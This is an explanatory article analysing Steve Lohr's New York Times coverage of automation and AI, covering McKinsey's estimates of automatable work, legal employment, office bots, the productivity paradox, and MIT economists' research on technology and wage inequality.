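# Steve Lohr's reporting on AI, automation and the future of jobs

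## Who Steve Lohr is and how he reports on automation

Steve Lohr is a journalist who has covered technology, business and economics for *The New York Times* since the early 1990s. Much of his work is about whether people lose their jobs or do them differently when software can do part of the work. He has explored this question by reporting on lawyers, office workers and the MIT economists who study automation and, in 2025, on radiologists and programmers. Automation here means using machines or software to do a task that a person did before. Augmentation is the milder case, in which the machine helps but the person keeps doing the task.

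Before covering technology, Lohr spent a decade abroad for The New York Times, in Tokyo, Manila and London, according to the Computer History Museum's biography, and then had brief stints as an editor, according to Simon & Schuster's author page. He was nominated for a Pulitzer in 1998 for his coverage of Microsoft's antitrust fight with the US government, according to Edge's profile. In 2013 he was on the team that won the Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting for a series on Apple and other technology companies. The citation praised the series for illustrating "the darker side of a changing global economy for workers and consumers". Fortune's *The New York Times gets its Pulitzer for picking on Apple* (2013) carried the complaint that Apple had made an easy target. Lohr has also written two books, which the World Science Festival's biography lists as *Go To* (2001), a history of software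 and computer programming, and *Data-ism* (2015), on data science and decision-making.

Lohr appears to still write for the Times, though this is not certain. His most recent bylined article found is *Companies Are Pouring Billions Into A.I. It Has Yet to Pay Off*, from August 2025. The technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger still called him a Times reporter that October, and Prowly's *Steve Lohr*, an entry in a database of media contacts, listed him as a technology and economics reporter there in December. The Prowly entry is weak evidence because such databases go out of date, but there is no clear public sign that he has left.

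### Inferring a reporter's outlook

News reporters rarely state their own opinions, so readers have to infer Lohr's. The best evidence is the claims he makes without attributing them to anyone. When he writes in the August 2025 article that AI is in most cases "still a long way from replacing workers", he cites no analyst or executive, so the judgment is his own. His choice of sources is also informative, since an economist who measures how companies use AI will give a different account from an executive who sells it. The order in which he uses them matters too, because a bold forecast reads differently when the next sentence casts doubt on it.

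These inferences can go wrong. An opening sentence may only paraphrase a study that Lohr names in the next one, which makes it hard to tell how far he endorses it. He may also be interested in a finding without agreeing with it. WNYC's *Steve Lohr* records that he went on the radio in January 2022 to discuss research that pointed to AI as a reason for widening economic disparity, which is some evidence against reading him as simply an optimist.

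Headlines are worse evidence, because editors usually write them and they have no room for the condition that makes a number true. For example, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that McKinsey, in a study of US work, stressed that its estimate was "not a forecast of job losses". Directly below that, the outlet printed the subheading "57 percent of work hours, 40 percent of jobs".

### The 2017 article and the study behind it

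*Robots Will Take Jobs, but Not as Fast as Some Fear* (2017) summarizes Lohr's usual account of automation. He begins by granting the premise ("The robots are coming"), then writes that automation will displace jobs more gradually than some alarming forecasts suggest. In an earlier article, *New Research Says Robots Are Unlikely to Eat Our Jobs*, Lohr similarly starts with the "angst" about digital technology and the dire warnings of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, then presents research on the other side.

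The framing is not Lohr's alone. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Will Devour Jobs More Slowly Than You Think* (2017) ran a day after his article. Both articles reported on the same new study from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, and the slow pace of automation was one of the study's findings.

McKinsey's researchers broke about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities and listed the capabilities that each activity requires. *A future that works*, a slide deck by the McKinsey consultant Kane (2017), uses retail salespeople as an example. Greeting customers is one of their activities, and the possible requirements include sensing emotion, fine motor skills and moving around a space. The researchers counted an activity as automatable if "currently demonstrated" technology, whether on the market or still in a laboratory, could meet its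 requirements.

As Lohr reported in The New York Times (2017), technology of this kind could automate 49 percent of the time that people worldwide spend on work activities, equal to $15.8 trillion in wages and 1.1 billion workers. (The institute's web summary puts the wages at almost $15 trillion.) The 1.1 billion figure is those hours expressed as full-time workers. The hours are spread across a workforce about twice that size, so the figure is not a count of people about to lose their jobs.

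Lohr also reported that only 5 percent of jobs could be automated entirely. McKinsey Global Institute's *Harnessing automation for a future that works* gives the figure as less than 5 percent of *occupations*. The two figures can differ because some occupations employ far more people than others. Either way, the contrast with the 49 percent figure conveys the article's main message, which Lohr attributed to the report: in the near term, automation would transform work more than it eliminated jobs.

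Technical possibility also sets only an upper limit on how much automation employers adopt. Cost is the most obvious constraint, since an employer has little use for a machine that can do a clerk's filing if it costs more than the clerk. Where workers are plentiful and wages low, the machine has to be cheaper still. Regulators may insist that a person approve the work, and customers or staff may refuse to deal with a machine at all. McKinsey's scenarios, which took such factors into account, had machines able to take over half of today's work activities by 2055, give or take up to 20 years. That range is so wide that it supports little beyond the claim that the change will not happen "overnight".

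McKinsey has since raised its estimate of what is technically possible. The November 2025 study, as Robotics and Automation News reported, estimated that software agents could in theory perform tasks that fill 44 percent of US work hours and robots another 13 percent, for the total of 57 percent in the subheading. The 49 percent was for the whole world, not just the United States, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure eight years' progress.

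### Why automating tasks can still cut jobs

The 5 percent figure is more comforting than it should be. Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week, and software takes over 40 percent of those 400 hours. The remaining 240 hours are enough work for six people. The employer can now get the same output with four fewer workers, even though none of the ten jobs was fully automatable.

All ten keep their jobs only if output grows by about 67 percent (400/240 ≈ 1.67), enough to fill 400 human hours again. If it grows by 30 percent, the employer needs roughly eight people. In general, when software takes over a share *s* of the hours, output must grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep everyone employed. That is 25 percent for a fifth of the hours and 96 percent for McKinsey's 49 percent.

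Whether output grows that much depends on demand. In the simplest case, wages are the only cost, the software is free and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price falls by 40 percent. If customers then buy 67 percent more, they spend the same amount as before and all ten workers stay. Employment rises if the lower price leads customers to spend more in total, and falls if they spend less. In practice, someone has to check the software's work, which reduces the hours saved, and an employer may use spare time to improve quality or shorten the week. But whether employment rises or falls still depends on demand, which a count of automatable tasks doesn't measure.

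An industry can shrink while the wider economy does well. An interviewee in McKinsey's *What can history teach us about technology and jobs?* gives the example of horse-drawn carriages, an industry that cars destroyed over about three decades while filling stations and repair shops grew up elsewhere. The McKinsey Global Institute similarly conceded in its 2017 summary that effects which look slow across an economy could be "quite fast" for individual workers whose activities machines take over. It also assumed in its productivity estimates that displaced people find other jobs. This limits how far readers can rely on the 2017 article, because the study offers decent evidence that whole occupations will rarely disappear but much less evidence about how many people each one will employ.

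### The 2025 article and the productivity paradox

Eight years later, Lohr took the same approach in his August 2025 article on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, and wrote about the gap between what the technology can do and what employers get out of it. His central finding again came from McKinsey, which found that nearly eight in ten companies reported using generative AI and just as many reported "no significant bottom-line impact". Spending was on course to rise 94 percent in 2025, to $61.9 billion, according to the research firm IDC. S&P Global, a data firm that surveyed more than 1,000 technology and business managers, found that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI pilot projects by the end of 2024, up from 17 percent a year earlier.

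Midway through, Lohr quotes Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicting that AI will replace "literally half" of US white-collar workers. He immediately qualifies this in his own voice, writing that any such change depends on "the real-world testing ground of many businesses". He then cites Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT, who says that raw technological power will not determine how quickly AI transforms the economy. Lohr also gives McAfee the last word, and discloses that McAfee is a founder of an AI-consulting firm.

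The company examples show how real gains can fail to appear in financial results. USAA, an insurer and bank for military families, gave its 16,000 customer service workers an AI assistant. The workers liked it, but the company had not yet calculated a financial return. The Oman Observer (2025) includes a passage, missing from some reprints, on the building-equipment supplier Johnson Controls. An app cut 10 to 15 minutes from the company's repair calls, which took an hour or more. It saved up to a quarter of the time on a call, but fewer than 2,000 of the company's 25,000 field workers had it. If calls are spread evenly among those workers, the app saved at most 2 percent of the field force's total time on repair calls.

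At JPMorgan Chase, about 200,000 employees had access to an AI assistant. Roughly half used it regularly and reported spending up to four hours less a week on basic office tasks. At most, that equals the working week of 10,000 people. But the savings are spread across 100,000 people, and the bank earns nothing from them until it produces more or pays for fewer hours. In the report that Lohr drew on, which Wladawsky-Berger summarises, McKinsey similarly said that companies had quickly rolled out general-purpose chatbots whose benefits were thin and hard to measure, while about 90 percent of the more specialised uses remained stuck in pilot projects.

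Lohr calls this the productivity paradox, meaning heavy spending on a new technology without a matching measured gain in output per worker. The phrase goes back to the computer boom of the 1980s. The economist Robert Solow wrote in the Times in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". In a February article on the parallel with the 1980s, Fortune (2026) reports the slowdown behind Solow's remark, with US productivity growth falling from 2.9 percent a year before 1973 to 1.1 percent after it.

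Growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, once companies had reorganised their work around computers and the internet. Electricity had taken longer, and Wladawsky-Berger notes that factories needed about 40 years, until the 1920s, to rebuild themselves around it. Lohr relies on this history when he writes, without attribution, that early exuberance and a "hard slog" came before the transformation in past cases. It is a reasonable guess about AI, but he cites only cases that ended in success, and a technology that never paid off would have looked the same in its early years. That same month, Fortune (2026) quoted a more guarded "Maybe not" from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, about a delayed payoff.

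Both of these articles rely heavily on McKinsey, which has an interest in the subject. Lohr observes that the winners so far have been the suppliers of AI technology "and advice". McKinsey sells advice, and the report he cites was a guide for chief executives to the next kind of AI they should adopt. That interest doesn't make the survey wrong, and the finding that most clients have little to show for their spending reflects poorly on firms that sell advice.

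The same firm's later data mostly support him. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), published that August, reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* says they came from 97 nations. Eighty percent said that AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as a year before, even though the share of organisations scaling AI up across the business had risen from 38 to 44 percent. (The 37 percent figure and Lohr's "eight in ten" come from different questions, so they don't form a trend.) One in five said that running costs had limited their use of AI, a new form of the economic constraint in the 2017 study. Nearly three-quarters of the small group with large gains had fundamentally redesigned their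 workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest, which is consistent with the history of electric factories.

In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, 14 percent reported that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who took part in both years, so a change in who answered does not explain the gap. Because these are shares of respondents, a company that cut a fifth of its staff counts the same as one that cut a twentieth. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has since risen to 39 percent. If expectations overshoot by the same ratio, about 17 percent will report cuts in 2027. That ratio may not hold, because coding agents and other tools that complete whole pieces of work were spreading fast among large companies by mid-2026.

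Economists disagree about whether AI's economy-wide payoff has begun. Fortune (2026) reported in May that gains for individual workers, potentially a full workday a week in one London School of Economics study, had yet to appear in the national data. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas had at first taken the same position, but in March 2026 judged that a large upward revision to the aggregate figures showed signs of AI. If Imas is right, the payoff began to show within about seven months of Lohr's article, in which Lohr thought it could be years away.

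## Lawyers and office workers: the articles of 2017 to 2023

In March 2011 John Markoff, another technology reporter at *The New York Times*, published an article there about legal software, under the headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Lohr later used the headline as an example of a prediction that failed.

Markoff wrote about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011) quotes his comparison of costs. In 1978, five television studios spent more than $2.2 million examining six million documents, or about 37 cents each. In January 2011, the firm Blackstone Discovery helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000, or under 7 cents each even before adjusting for inflation. *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost* (Recht, 2011) reproduces a passage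 in which one of Markoff's interviewees estimated that one lawyer would be enough for work that had once required 500. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, doubted that such software explained much of young lawyers' trouble finding work and mainly blamed the recession.

Lohr gave a calmer account six years later in *A.I. Is Doing Legal Work. But It Won't Replace Lawyers, Yet* (March 2017). Citing recent research and the people building the software, he wrote that law firms would adopt AI in a "slow, task-by-task process". Advising clients, writing briefs, negotiating and appearing in court seemed out of AI's reach "for a while".

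Some of his examples were less reassuring than the headline. According to *Experts say AI isn't replacing lawyers*, the ABA Journal's summary of the article, the start-up Ross Intelligence needed a day to deliver a legal memo because people had to rewrite the program's output. But James Yoon, a patent lawyer in California, said that big patent lawsuits now needed fewer people. He added that clients wouldn't pay for routine work and that technology was making more of the work routine.

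### How Remus and Levy reached 13 percent

Lohr's main evidence was *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), a study by Dana Remus, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, and Frank Levy, a labour economist at MIT. They objected that people were predicting the end of junior lawyers' jobs without knowing how much time juniors spent on the work that software could do.

They got their data from Sky Analytics, a company that analyses law firms' invoices for corporate clients. Lawyers label each item on an invoice with one of 114 standard task codes, which Remus and Levy grouped into 13 kinds of work. They also interviewed computer scientists, software developers and lawyers over 18 months, and judged whether software would have a strong, moderate or light effect on each kind of work. The table gives the shares of hours at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. The last column multiplies each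 share by the cut in hours that Remus and Levy assumed.

| Effect | Main kinds of work | Share of hours | Assumed cut | Hours lost, as a share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, drafting, case administration, due diligence, research | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5% |
| Light | Court appearances, legal writing, advising clients, fact investigation, negotiation | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |

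The last column adds up to 13.8 percent, slightly above the 13 percent that Remus and Levy report from the 2014 hours. Document review, the work in Markoff's headline, accounts for only a quarter of the loss. Legal analysis and strategy accounts for more, because lawyers spend 28.5 percent of their time on it.

The shares of hours are decent evidence, although lawyers have some discretion in how they label their time. The assumed cuts have much weaker support. Remus and Levy deliberately set the 85 percent high, took the 19 percent from a case study of clerical work at a large bank, and took the 5 percent from research on electronic medical records. They concede that some readers may find the calculation unhelpful.

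The 13 percent cut in hours assumes that firms install all the technology at once. Since law firms are slow to adopt technology, Remus and Levy thought it more realistic to spread the change over five years, at 2.5 percent a year. Lohr reported both figures. They differ mainly in speed, though the yearly one sounds much milder. After five years at 2.5 percent, 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.881 of the hours remain, a cut of 11.9 percent.

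Both figures also hold only if the amount of legal work stays fixed. Demand would have to grow by 15 percent, or nearly 3 percent a year for five years, to offset the 13 percent cut. That was a lot to expect in 2017, because billable hours at large US firms had barely grown since 2010.

Another problem with using the study against the 2011 headline is that the invoices don't cover contract lawyers, who were a large part of the "armies". Clients had spent years pressing firms to give document review to these cheap lawyers before 2012, when a federal judge first approved the use of discovery software that works from a sample. Lawyers mark perhaps one or two thousand documents as relevant or not, and the software fits a statistical model to the word patterns and uses it to score the rest. Remus and Levy's interviewees said that software had replaced some contract lawyers, but that the growing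 volume of documents had kept their numbers up. If so, Markoff was right that software could do the task but wrong about what it would do to the number of jobs, though this rests on interviews rather than a count.

### Office work in 2018

Lohr found a similar pattern in the back office. *'The Beginning of a Wave'*, published in August 2018 and reprinted by WRAL, described software "bots" that enter numbers into spreadsheets, check customer records and make payments. His main example was State Auto, an Ohio insurer whose 30 bots saved an estimated 25,000 hours a year, the work of about a dozen people. An auditor there had handed about an hour of daily data entry to a bot and said no one missed the work.

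State Auto hoped to save 75,000 hours by 2020. Lohr calculated that this equaled the work of fewer than 40 of its 1,900 employees, or about 2 percent. The company had no plan to cut jobs, but he noted that it would probably hire a few dozen fewer people than it otherwise would. This effect of automation is easy to miss because nobody loses a job, but applicants have fewer openings.

The research firm Forrester forecast that bots would do the work of nearly 4.3 million people worldwide by 2021. Lohr also cautioned that this did not necessarily mean 4.3 million layoffs, since bots might do work that no person had done before and people might move to new jobs.

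### Generative AI and the rising tide

In April 2023, ChatGPT prompted Lohr to write about lawyers again in *A.I. Is Coming for Lawyers, Again*, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Does AI threaten lawyers?* He begins with the failed warnings of a decade earlier and writes that employment in the legal profession had since grown faster than the US workforce as a whole. He then predicts, in his own voice, that the new technology's impact is more likely to be "a steadily rising tide than a sudden tidal wave". He expects that some jobs will go, but that lawyers and paralegals will become more productive and new roles will appear.

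Lohr compares this forecast with several estimates of exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers at Princeton, the University of Pennsylvania and New York University had ranked legal services as the most exposed industry. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work, second only to office and administrative support at 46 percent. A study from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania found that for about 80 percent of US workers, AI would affect at least a tenth of their tasks.

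Manav Raj, one of the researchers who ranked the industries, told Work Shift, a news site about jobs and training, that a high score doesn't mean AI will replace workers or even make them much more productive. The Goldman figure is nearly double McKinsey's 2017 estimate that existing technology could automate 23 percent of a lawyer's job, but the two firms used different methods, so the ratio means little. Lohr reported the McKinsey estimate at the time, in a passage that HotAir quoted in *Sorry, a robot is not about to replace your lawyer*.

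Lohr describes how Valdemar Washington, a lawyer in Flint, Michigan, tested CoCounsel, a legal assistant that the start-up Casetext had built on the technology behind ChatGPT. Washington used it on a lawsuit that accused the city of overcharging residents for water and sewer services. He loaded more than 400 pages of documents, and within minutes CoCounsel produced a summary that pointed him to an important gap in the defence's case. He estimated that the same work would have taken him several hours. Bennett Borden, chief data scientist at the law firm DLA Piper, was also impressed, but told Lohr that the software struggled with open questions, such as which witnesses were most credible.

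Even if every lawyer saved as much time as Washington, law firms would have a reason to limit their use of AI. A firm that bills by the hour and finishes a four-hour job in ten minutes loses most of its fee, unless it finds more work or charges differently. Corporate clients could insist on paying for results, but Lohr points out that their top in-house lawyers typically came from big law firms and share those firms' traditions. Firms also had to protect clients' confidential data, and a lawyer who relied on a citation the software had made up could be sued for malpractice.

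The same article gives less comforting figures on clerical work. US employers had 1.3 million fewer secretaries, clerks and other office support workers than in 1990, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the Labor Department expected another 880,000 of these jobs to disappear by 2031. Michael Wolf, who ran the bureau's occupational projections, told Lohr that such changes tend to come gradually, over a decade or more. But the forecast implies a loss of 88,000 jobs a year even if it covers a full decade, compared with about 40,000 a year since 1990. Wolf thought it too early to say what generative AI would add.

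### The argument from past false alarms

Lohr expects gradual change "unless the past isn't a guide". Whether the past is a guide depends on why the 2011 alarm was false.

Some of the reasons, such as hourly billing and rules that reserve legal practice for licensed lawyers, apply however good the software gets. Remus and Levy add that litigation is a contest. If software saves both sides a week, each may spend that week looking for new ways to beat the other, and total hours may not fall. Lower prices can also lead clients to ask for more work. The founder of Kira, which sells contract-review software, told Work Shift that lawyers who now check only the biggest contracts in a takeover could check all of them. He has an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible.

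Other reasons don't apply to the newer software. The 2011 software threatened a task that took up little of large-firm lawyers' time. Lohr writes that it mainly identified, sorted and classified words, whereas the new kind generates text and seems able to do lawyers' "bread and butter" tasks. Remus and Levy had put legal writing among the lightly affected tasks because they thought computers at the time couldn't model the use of precedent. Work Shift describes a later experiment in New Zealand in which language models reviewed contracts as accurately as junior lawyers, within minutes and in some cases for pennies.

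If generative AI halved the time that lawyers spend on legal writing, drafting, and analysis and strategy, and every other assumption in their calculation stayed the same, the cut in hours would rise from about 14 percent to 29 percent. Demand for legal work would then have to grow by about 41 percent to keep everyone busy. Halving is only an illustration, but it isn't extreme compared with Washington's reduction from several hours to minutes.

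The historical record is also more mixed than Lohr's forecast suggests. He cites the personal computer and the internet as technologies that made people more productive and created new roles, but later in the same article he names both among the causes of the decline in office jobs. Because these technologies helped employment in one occupation and hurt it in another, history supports his expectation of gradual change better than it supports his optimism about lawyers.

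### Legal jobs since 2023

The forecast has held up well so far for total employment. Mehta (2026) reported in *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone* that US legal services had 1.2452 million jobs in July 2026, 1.8 percent more than a year before. Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* reports a further gain of 2,400 jobs that month. TaxProf Blog (2026) quotes a June article in which Reuters put five-year growth at 7.6 percent and inferred that AI tools had not yet affected staffing. That comparison overstates the trend because it starts in May 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

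Growth has been weak over a longer period. *U.S. Legal Sector Adds Jobs, but Long-Term Growth Remains Uneven*, a summary of earlier Reuters reporting, said that the sector employed barely more people than it had almost two decades before, and that technology continued to reduce firms' reliance on support staff. Lohr's claim that legal employment had grown faster than the workforce may still be true of lawyers alone, but he gives no figures for it. The monthly totals can't be used to check this, because they count lawyers, paralegals and assistants together.

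Steady employment would also be weak evidence about AI if lawyers hardly used it. Reuters described adoption as rapid, and some firms are investing in it. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports a commitment equal to ten 40-hour weeks. The new roles that Lohr expected have also appeared, in small numbers. AI companies hired 46 lawyers from the 200 largest US firms in the first half of 2026, according to LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026). LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that the law firm Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology posts. These figures don't measure how much legal work the software does.

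The forecast looks least secure on junior hiring. The National Association for Law Placement (NALP) tracks where US law graduates find work. Mehta reports that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 people from the Class of 2025, 7.5 percent fewer than from the previous class. This was the first such fall since the Class of 2014. But the class was also 7.0 percent smaller, so a graduate's chance of getting one of these jobs hardly changed, from 18.3 to 18.2 percent.

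NALP's *Employment for the Class of 2025* (2026) reports that graduates found over 2,700 fewer jobs across all employers. The federal government and public interest employers accounted for about a third of that loss, according to the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), and the federal government hired 37 percent fewer graduates. AI is unlikely to have caused either decline.

Large firms will probably take fewer people from the Class of 2026 as well, because they choose many of their new lawyers through summer programmes for students a year away from graduating, and those programmes have shrunk. NALP (2026) found that the average summer class per office fell from 10 in 2023 to 9 in 2024 and 8 in 2025. Above the Law cites a report by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting in which most law firms planned, through 2027, to favour experienced associates from other firms over new graduates. Among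 141 US and Canadian firms in a NALP Foundation survey, experienced hires already outnumbered entry-level ones in 2025, by 3,296 to 3,039.

Firms could have many reasons for that preference, but a few employers and analysts now cite AI. LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) calls MinterEllison the first major Australian law firm to admit that AI is reducing its graduate hiring. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports an analysis in which paralegal vacancies had fallen by more than 60 percent since 2023 while the number of qualified solicitors kept growing. Vacancies fall much faster than employment when employers stop replacing people who leave, so this doesn't mean that 60 percent of paralegals have lost their jobs. The pattern resembles what Lohr described at State Auto, where automation would reduce hiring without layoffs. If that is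 happening in law, total employment could keep rising for some time while the profession becomes harder to enter.

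## The MIT economists: the Work of the Future task force, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor

The MIT economists whose research Lohr covered in 2020, 2022 and 2024 are mainly concerned with what jobs pay, which a count of the jobs in an occupation doesn't show. They disagree about how much technology contributed to four decades of widening wage gaps and whether AI could narrow them.

### The task force and its four findings

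In November 2017 L. Rafael Reif, then MIT's president, asked the faculty to help explain how technology was changing work. The following spring he set up a task force with more than 20 faculty members, co-chaired by the labour economist David Autor and David Mindell, an engineer and historian of engineering. Lohr (2020), in *Don't Fear the Robots, and Other Lessons From a Study*, drew four findings from the task force's final report: most American workers had fared poorly, robots and AI would not bring a jobless future, training had to match employers' needs, and workers needed more power.

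For the first finding, Lohr wrote that the real wages of men without four-year degrees had fallen 10 to 20 percent since 1980. This matches Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020), *The Work of the Future*, which compares average weekly earnings in 1980 and 2017, after inflation, for men who left high school early, finished it or had some college. Men with degrees gained 25 to 50 percent over that period. They caution that no single price index captures 40 years of change in living standards, and that purchasing power has probably risen faster than these figures suggest. But a better index would also raise measured productivity, so it would do little to close the gap that worried them. Output per hour rose 66 percent between 1978 and 2016, while the median worker's compensation rose 9 percent.

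Lohr reported that Autor blamed American institutions rather than technology, since other countries had similar technology without the same inequality. The final report attributes the inequality to technology, trade and institutions together. The institutional causes it lists include the decline of collective bargaining, which covered 26 percent of US workers in 1979 and 12 percent in 2017, and a federal minimum wage that lost about 35 percent of its real value.

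OECD figures that Autor and colleagues cite allow a rough test. Between 1995 and 2013, productivity outgrew the median wage by 1.3 percentage points a year in the United States, 0.7 points in Canada and Japan, and 0.2 points in Germany and Norway. If technology accounts for the whole gap in those other countries and had the same effect in the US, factors peculiar to the US account for 46 to 85 percent of the American gap. This loosely supports Autor. But German institutions may have offset equally strong pressure from technology, in which case dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense.

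The second finding includes a forecast that industrialised countries would have "more job openings than workers to fill them" for two decades. In its interim report, the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2019) based this mostly demographic forecast on slower labour force growth, a rising ratio of retirees to workers and tighter immigration rules.

The task force relied on history and company visits to assess the technology. More than 60 percent of the jobs Americans did in 2018 were of kinds that didn't exist in 1940, though Autor and colleagues concede that no economic law makes new work keep pace with the loss of old work. Lohr cited a machine that could put doughnuts in a box but couldn't pack anything else. He also noted that cost and a lack of expertise slowed the use of robots in small and medium-sized manufacturers, which provide 43 percent of US manufacturing jobs.

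This evidence has become outdated faster than the demographic evidence. In 2019 the task force thought AI was a long way from reading the news and re-planning a supply chain in response. By early 2026 companies were widely deploying AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, so the slow pace that the researchers saw in factories is a poor guide to office work. The forecast runs to about 2040 and could still come true.

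Jobs can also be plentiful but poorly paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the US to add about 6 million jobs between 2019 and 2029, with 4.8 million of them in 30 occupations. Two-thirds of those 4.8 million, about 3.2 million, were in occupations that paid less than the median wage. Lohr's first finding is good reason for readers to worry about their wages, despite his headline about not fearing the robots.

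The last two findings are about policy. On training, Lohr quoted Annette Parker, a community college president in Minnesota, who called public-private partnerships "the key ingredient for success". One of her examples was mechatronics, a mix of mechanical, electronic and digital skills for maintaining modern machinery. Experts in the field earned around $80,000 a year. The task force wanted more federal money for community colleges and a tax credit for employers who train their staff. It admitted that retraining programmes for displaced adults had so far had limited success.

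It proposed giving workers more power through a federal minimum wage of at least 40 percent of the national median, broader unemployment insurance, and collective bargaining for groups such as domestic workers and freelancers. It also proposed ending some tax breaks for buying machinery. ITIF (2020), a think tank that favours faster automation, objected to a task force brief on this subject that Acemoglu co-wrote, arguing that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth.

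### Acemoglu and Restrepo on wages

Fourteen months later, *Economists Pin More Blame on Tech for Rising Inequality* (Lohr, 2022) profiled Acemoglu's research, which attributes much more of the rise in inequality to technology than Autor had. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) attributes 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to the falling relative wages of workers who did routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

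Dizikes (2022) describes their data in *Study*, an article for MIT News. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided workers into about 500 groups by characteristics such as sex, education, age and ethnicity, and followed each group's wages from 1980 to 2016. They used data on 49 industries to estimate where machines and software had replaced labour. They then worked out how much of each group's work automation had taken over, and found that the groups that lost more tasks also had worse wage growth. They estimated that automation cut the real wages of women without a high school degree by 2.3 percent and those of men without one by 8.8 percent. Those men's earnings fell by 15 percent in total, so automation would account for nearly three-fifths of the drop.

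The 50 to 70 percent figure covers only pay gaps between groups, not the growing gaps among people of the same age, sex and education, or most of the rise in pay at the very top. EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* puts about 60 percent of the growth in wage inequality within education groups. If automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the other 40 percent, it explains 20 to 28 percent of the total. The real share is probably higher, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's groups are much finer than education groups, but their result doesn't mean that automation caused half of all the growth in American inequality.

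### So-so technology

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for automation that replaces workers but raises productivity little. Suppose a worker is paid $20 to do a task. The worker loses that $20 whether a machine does the task for $19 or for $5, but the first machine saves $1 and the second saves $15.

The saving can create work for others, because the firm can cut its price and sell more, or its customers and owners can spend the money on something else. Over 1,000 such tasks, workers lose $20,000 in wages with either machine, but the saving that could pay for other work is $1,000 with the first and $15,000 with the second. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that so-so technologies threaten jobs and wages more than "brilliant" ones do. Even the $5 machine may be bad for the person it displaces, who may not be able to do the new work.

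The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future gave self-checkout kiosks and automated telephone agents as examples. A kiosk shifts the cashier's task to a customer who is worse at it. Electric lighting, by contrast, displaced some people in the gas-lighting trade but let factories run night shifts and helped workers do precise work faster.

Acemoglu also argues that the tax code encourages firms to buy so-so machines. According to Brown, a writer for MIT's business school, he and his co-authors put the average tax rate on labour at 25 percent and the rate on capital, such as equipment and software, at 5 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. (Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* puts the labour rate above 28.5 percent.)

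This example simplifies by treating both rates as surcharges on the cost of the task. Before tax, the worker who costs the employer $20 costs $16, and the $19 machine costs about $18.10. The employer buys the machine even though the worker does the task with fewer resources. If both rates were 25 percent, the machine would cost about $22.60 and the employer would keep the worker. Real taxes on capital fall on the income it earns, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

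The Tax Foundation objects that this argument ignores the productive work checkout staff can do once they no longer work the tills. That is a fair point about total output. But the new work helps the staff only if it pays as well as the old, and the wages of men without degrees suggest that many people's next jobs paid less.

In a follow-up study published in May 2026, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that some automation makes the economy less productive. Suppose the worker who gets $20 for the task could earn only $15 elsewhere, because this employer pays more than others for similar workers. The $19 machine still saves the employer $1. But it uses $19 of resources to replace labour worth $15 elsewhere, so the economy loses $4. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, reports their estimate that firms' targeting of better-paid workers in this way offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains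 between 1980 and 2016. They now attribute 52 percent of the growth in inequality to automation, near the bottom of their earlier range, with about 10 of those percentage points due to this targeting.

### Objections to blaming automation

Critics on opposite political sides reject Acemoglu's account. In *Automation Is Not to Blame for the Growth of Income Inequality* (2021), ITIF, which wants more automation, names him as the biggest proponent of the claim that automation is to blame. It replies that automation was much faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when inequality fell. The labour economist Lawrence Mishel wants a better balance of power in the labour market. His *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression* (2022) instead blames employers' growing power over their workers.

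Figures from EPI, a left-leaning think tank, support their point about timing. US labour productivity grew 3.3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but only 1.3 percent from 2007 to 2016. Growth in software investment fell from about 16 percent a year before 2002 to about 4 percent after 2007.

The productivity figures are weak evidence against Acemoglu, because so-so technology by definition displaces workers without raising productivity much. The slowdown in software investment is harder for him to explain. His best reply is probably that how fast automation proceeds matters less than whose tasks it takes over and whether new work appears for those workers. Factories automated quickly after the war, but displaced workers may have had better jobs to go to.

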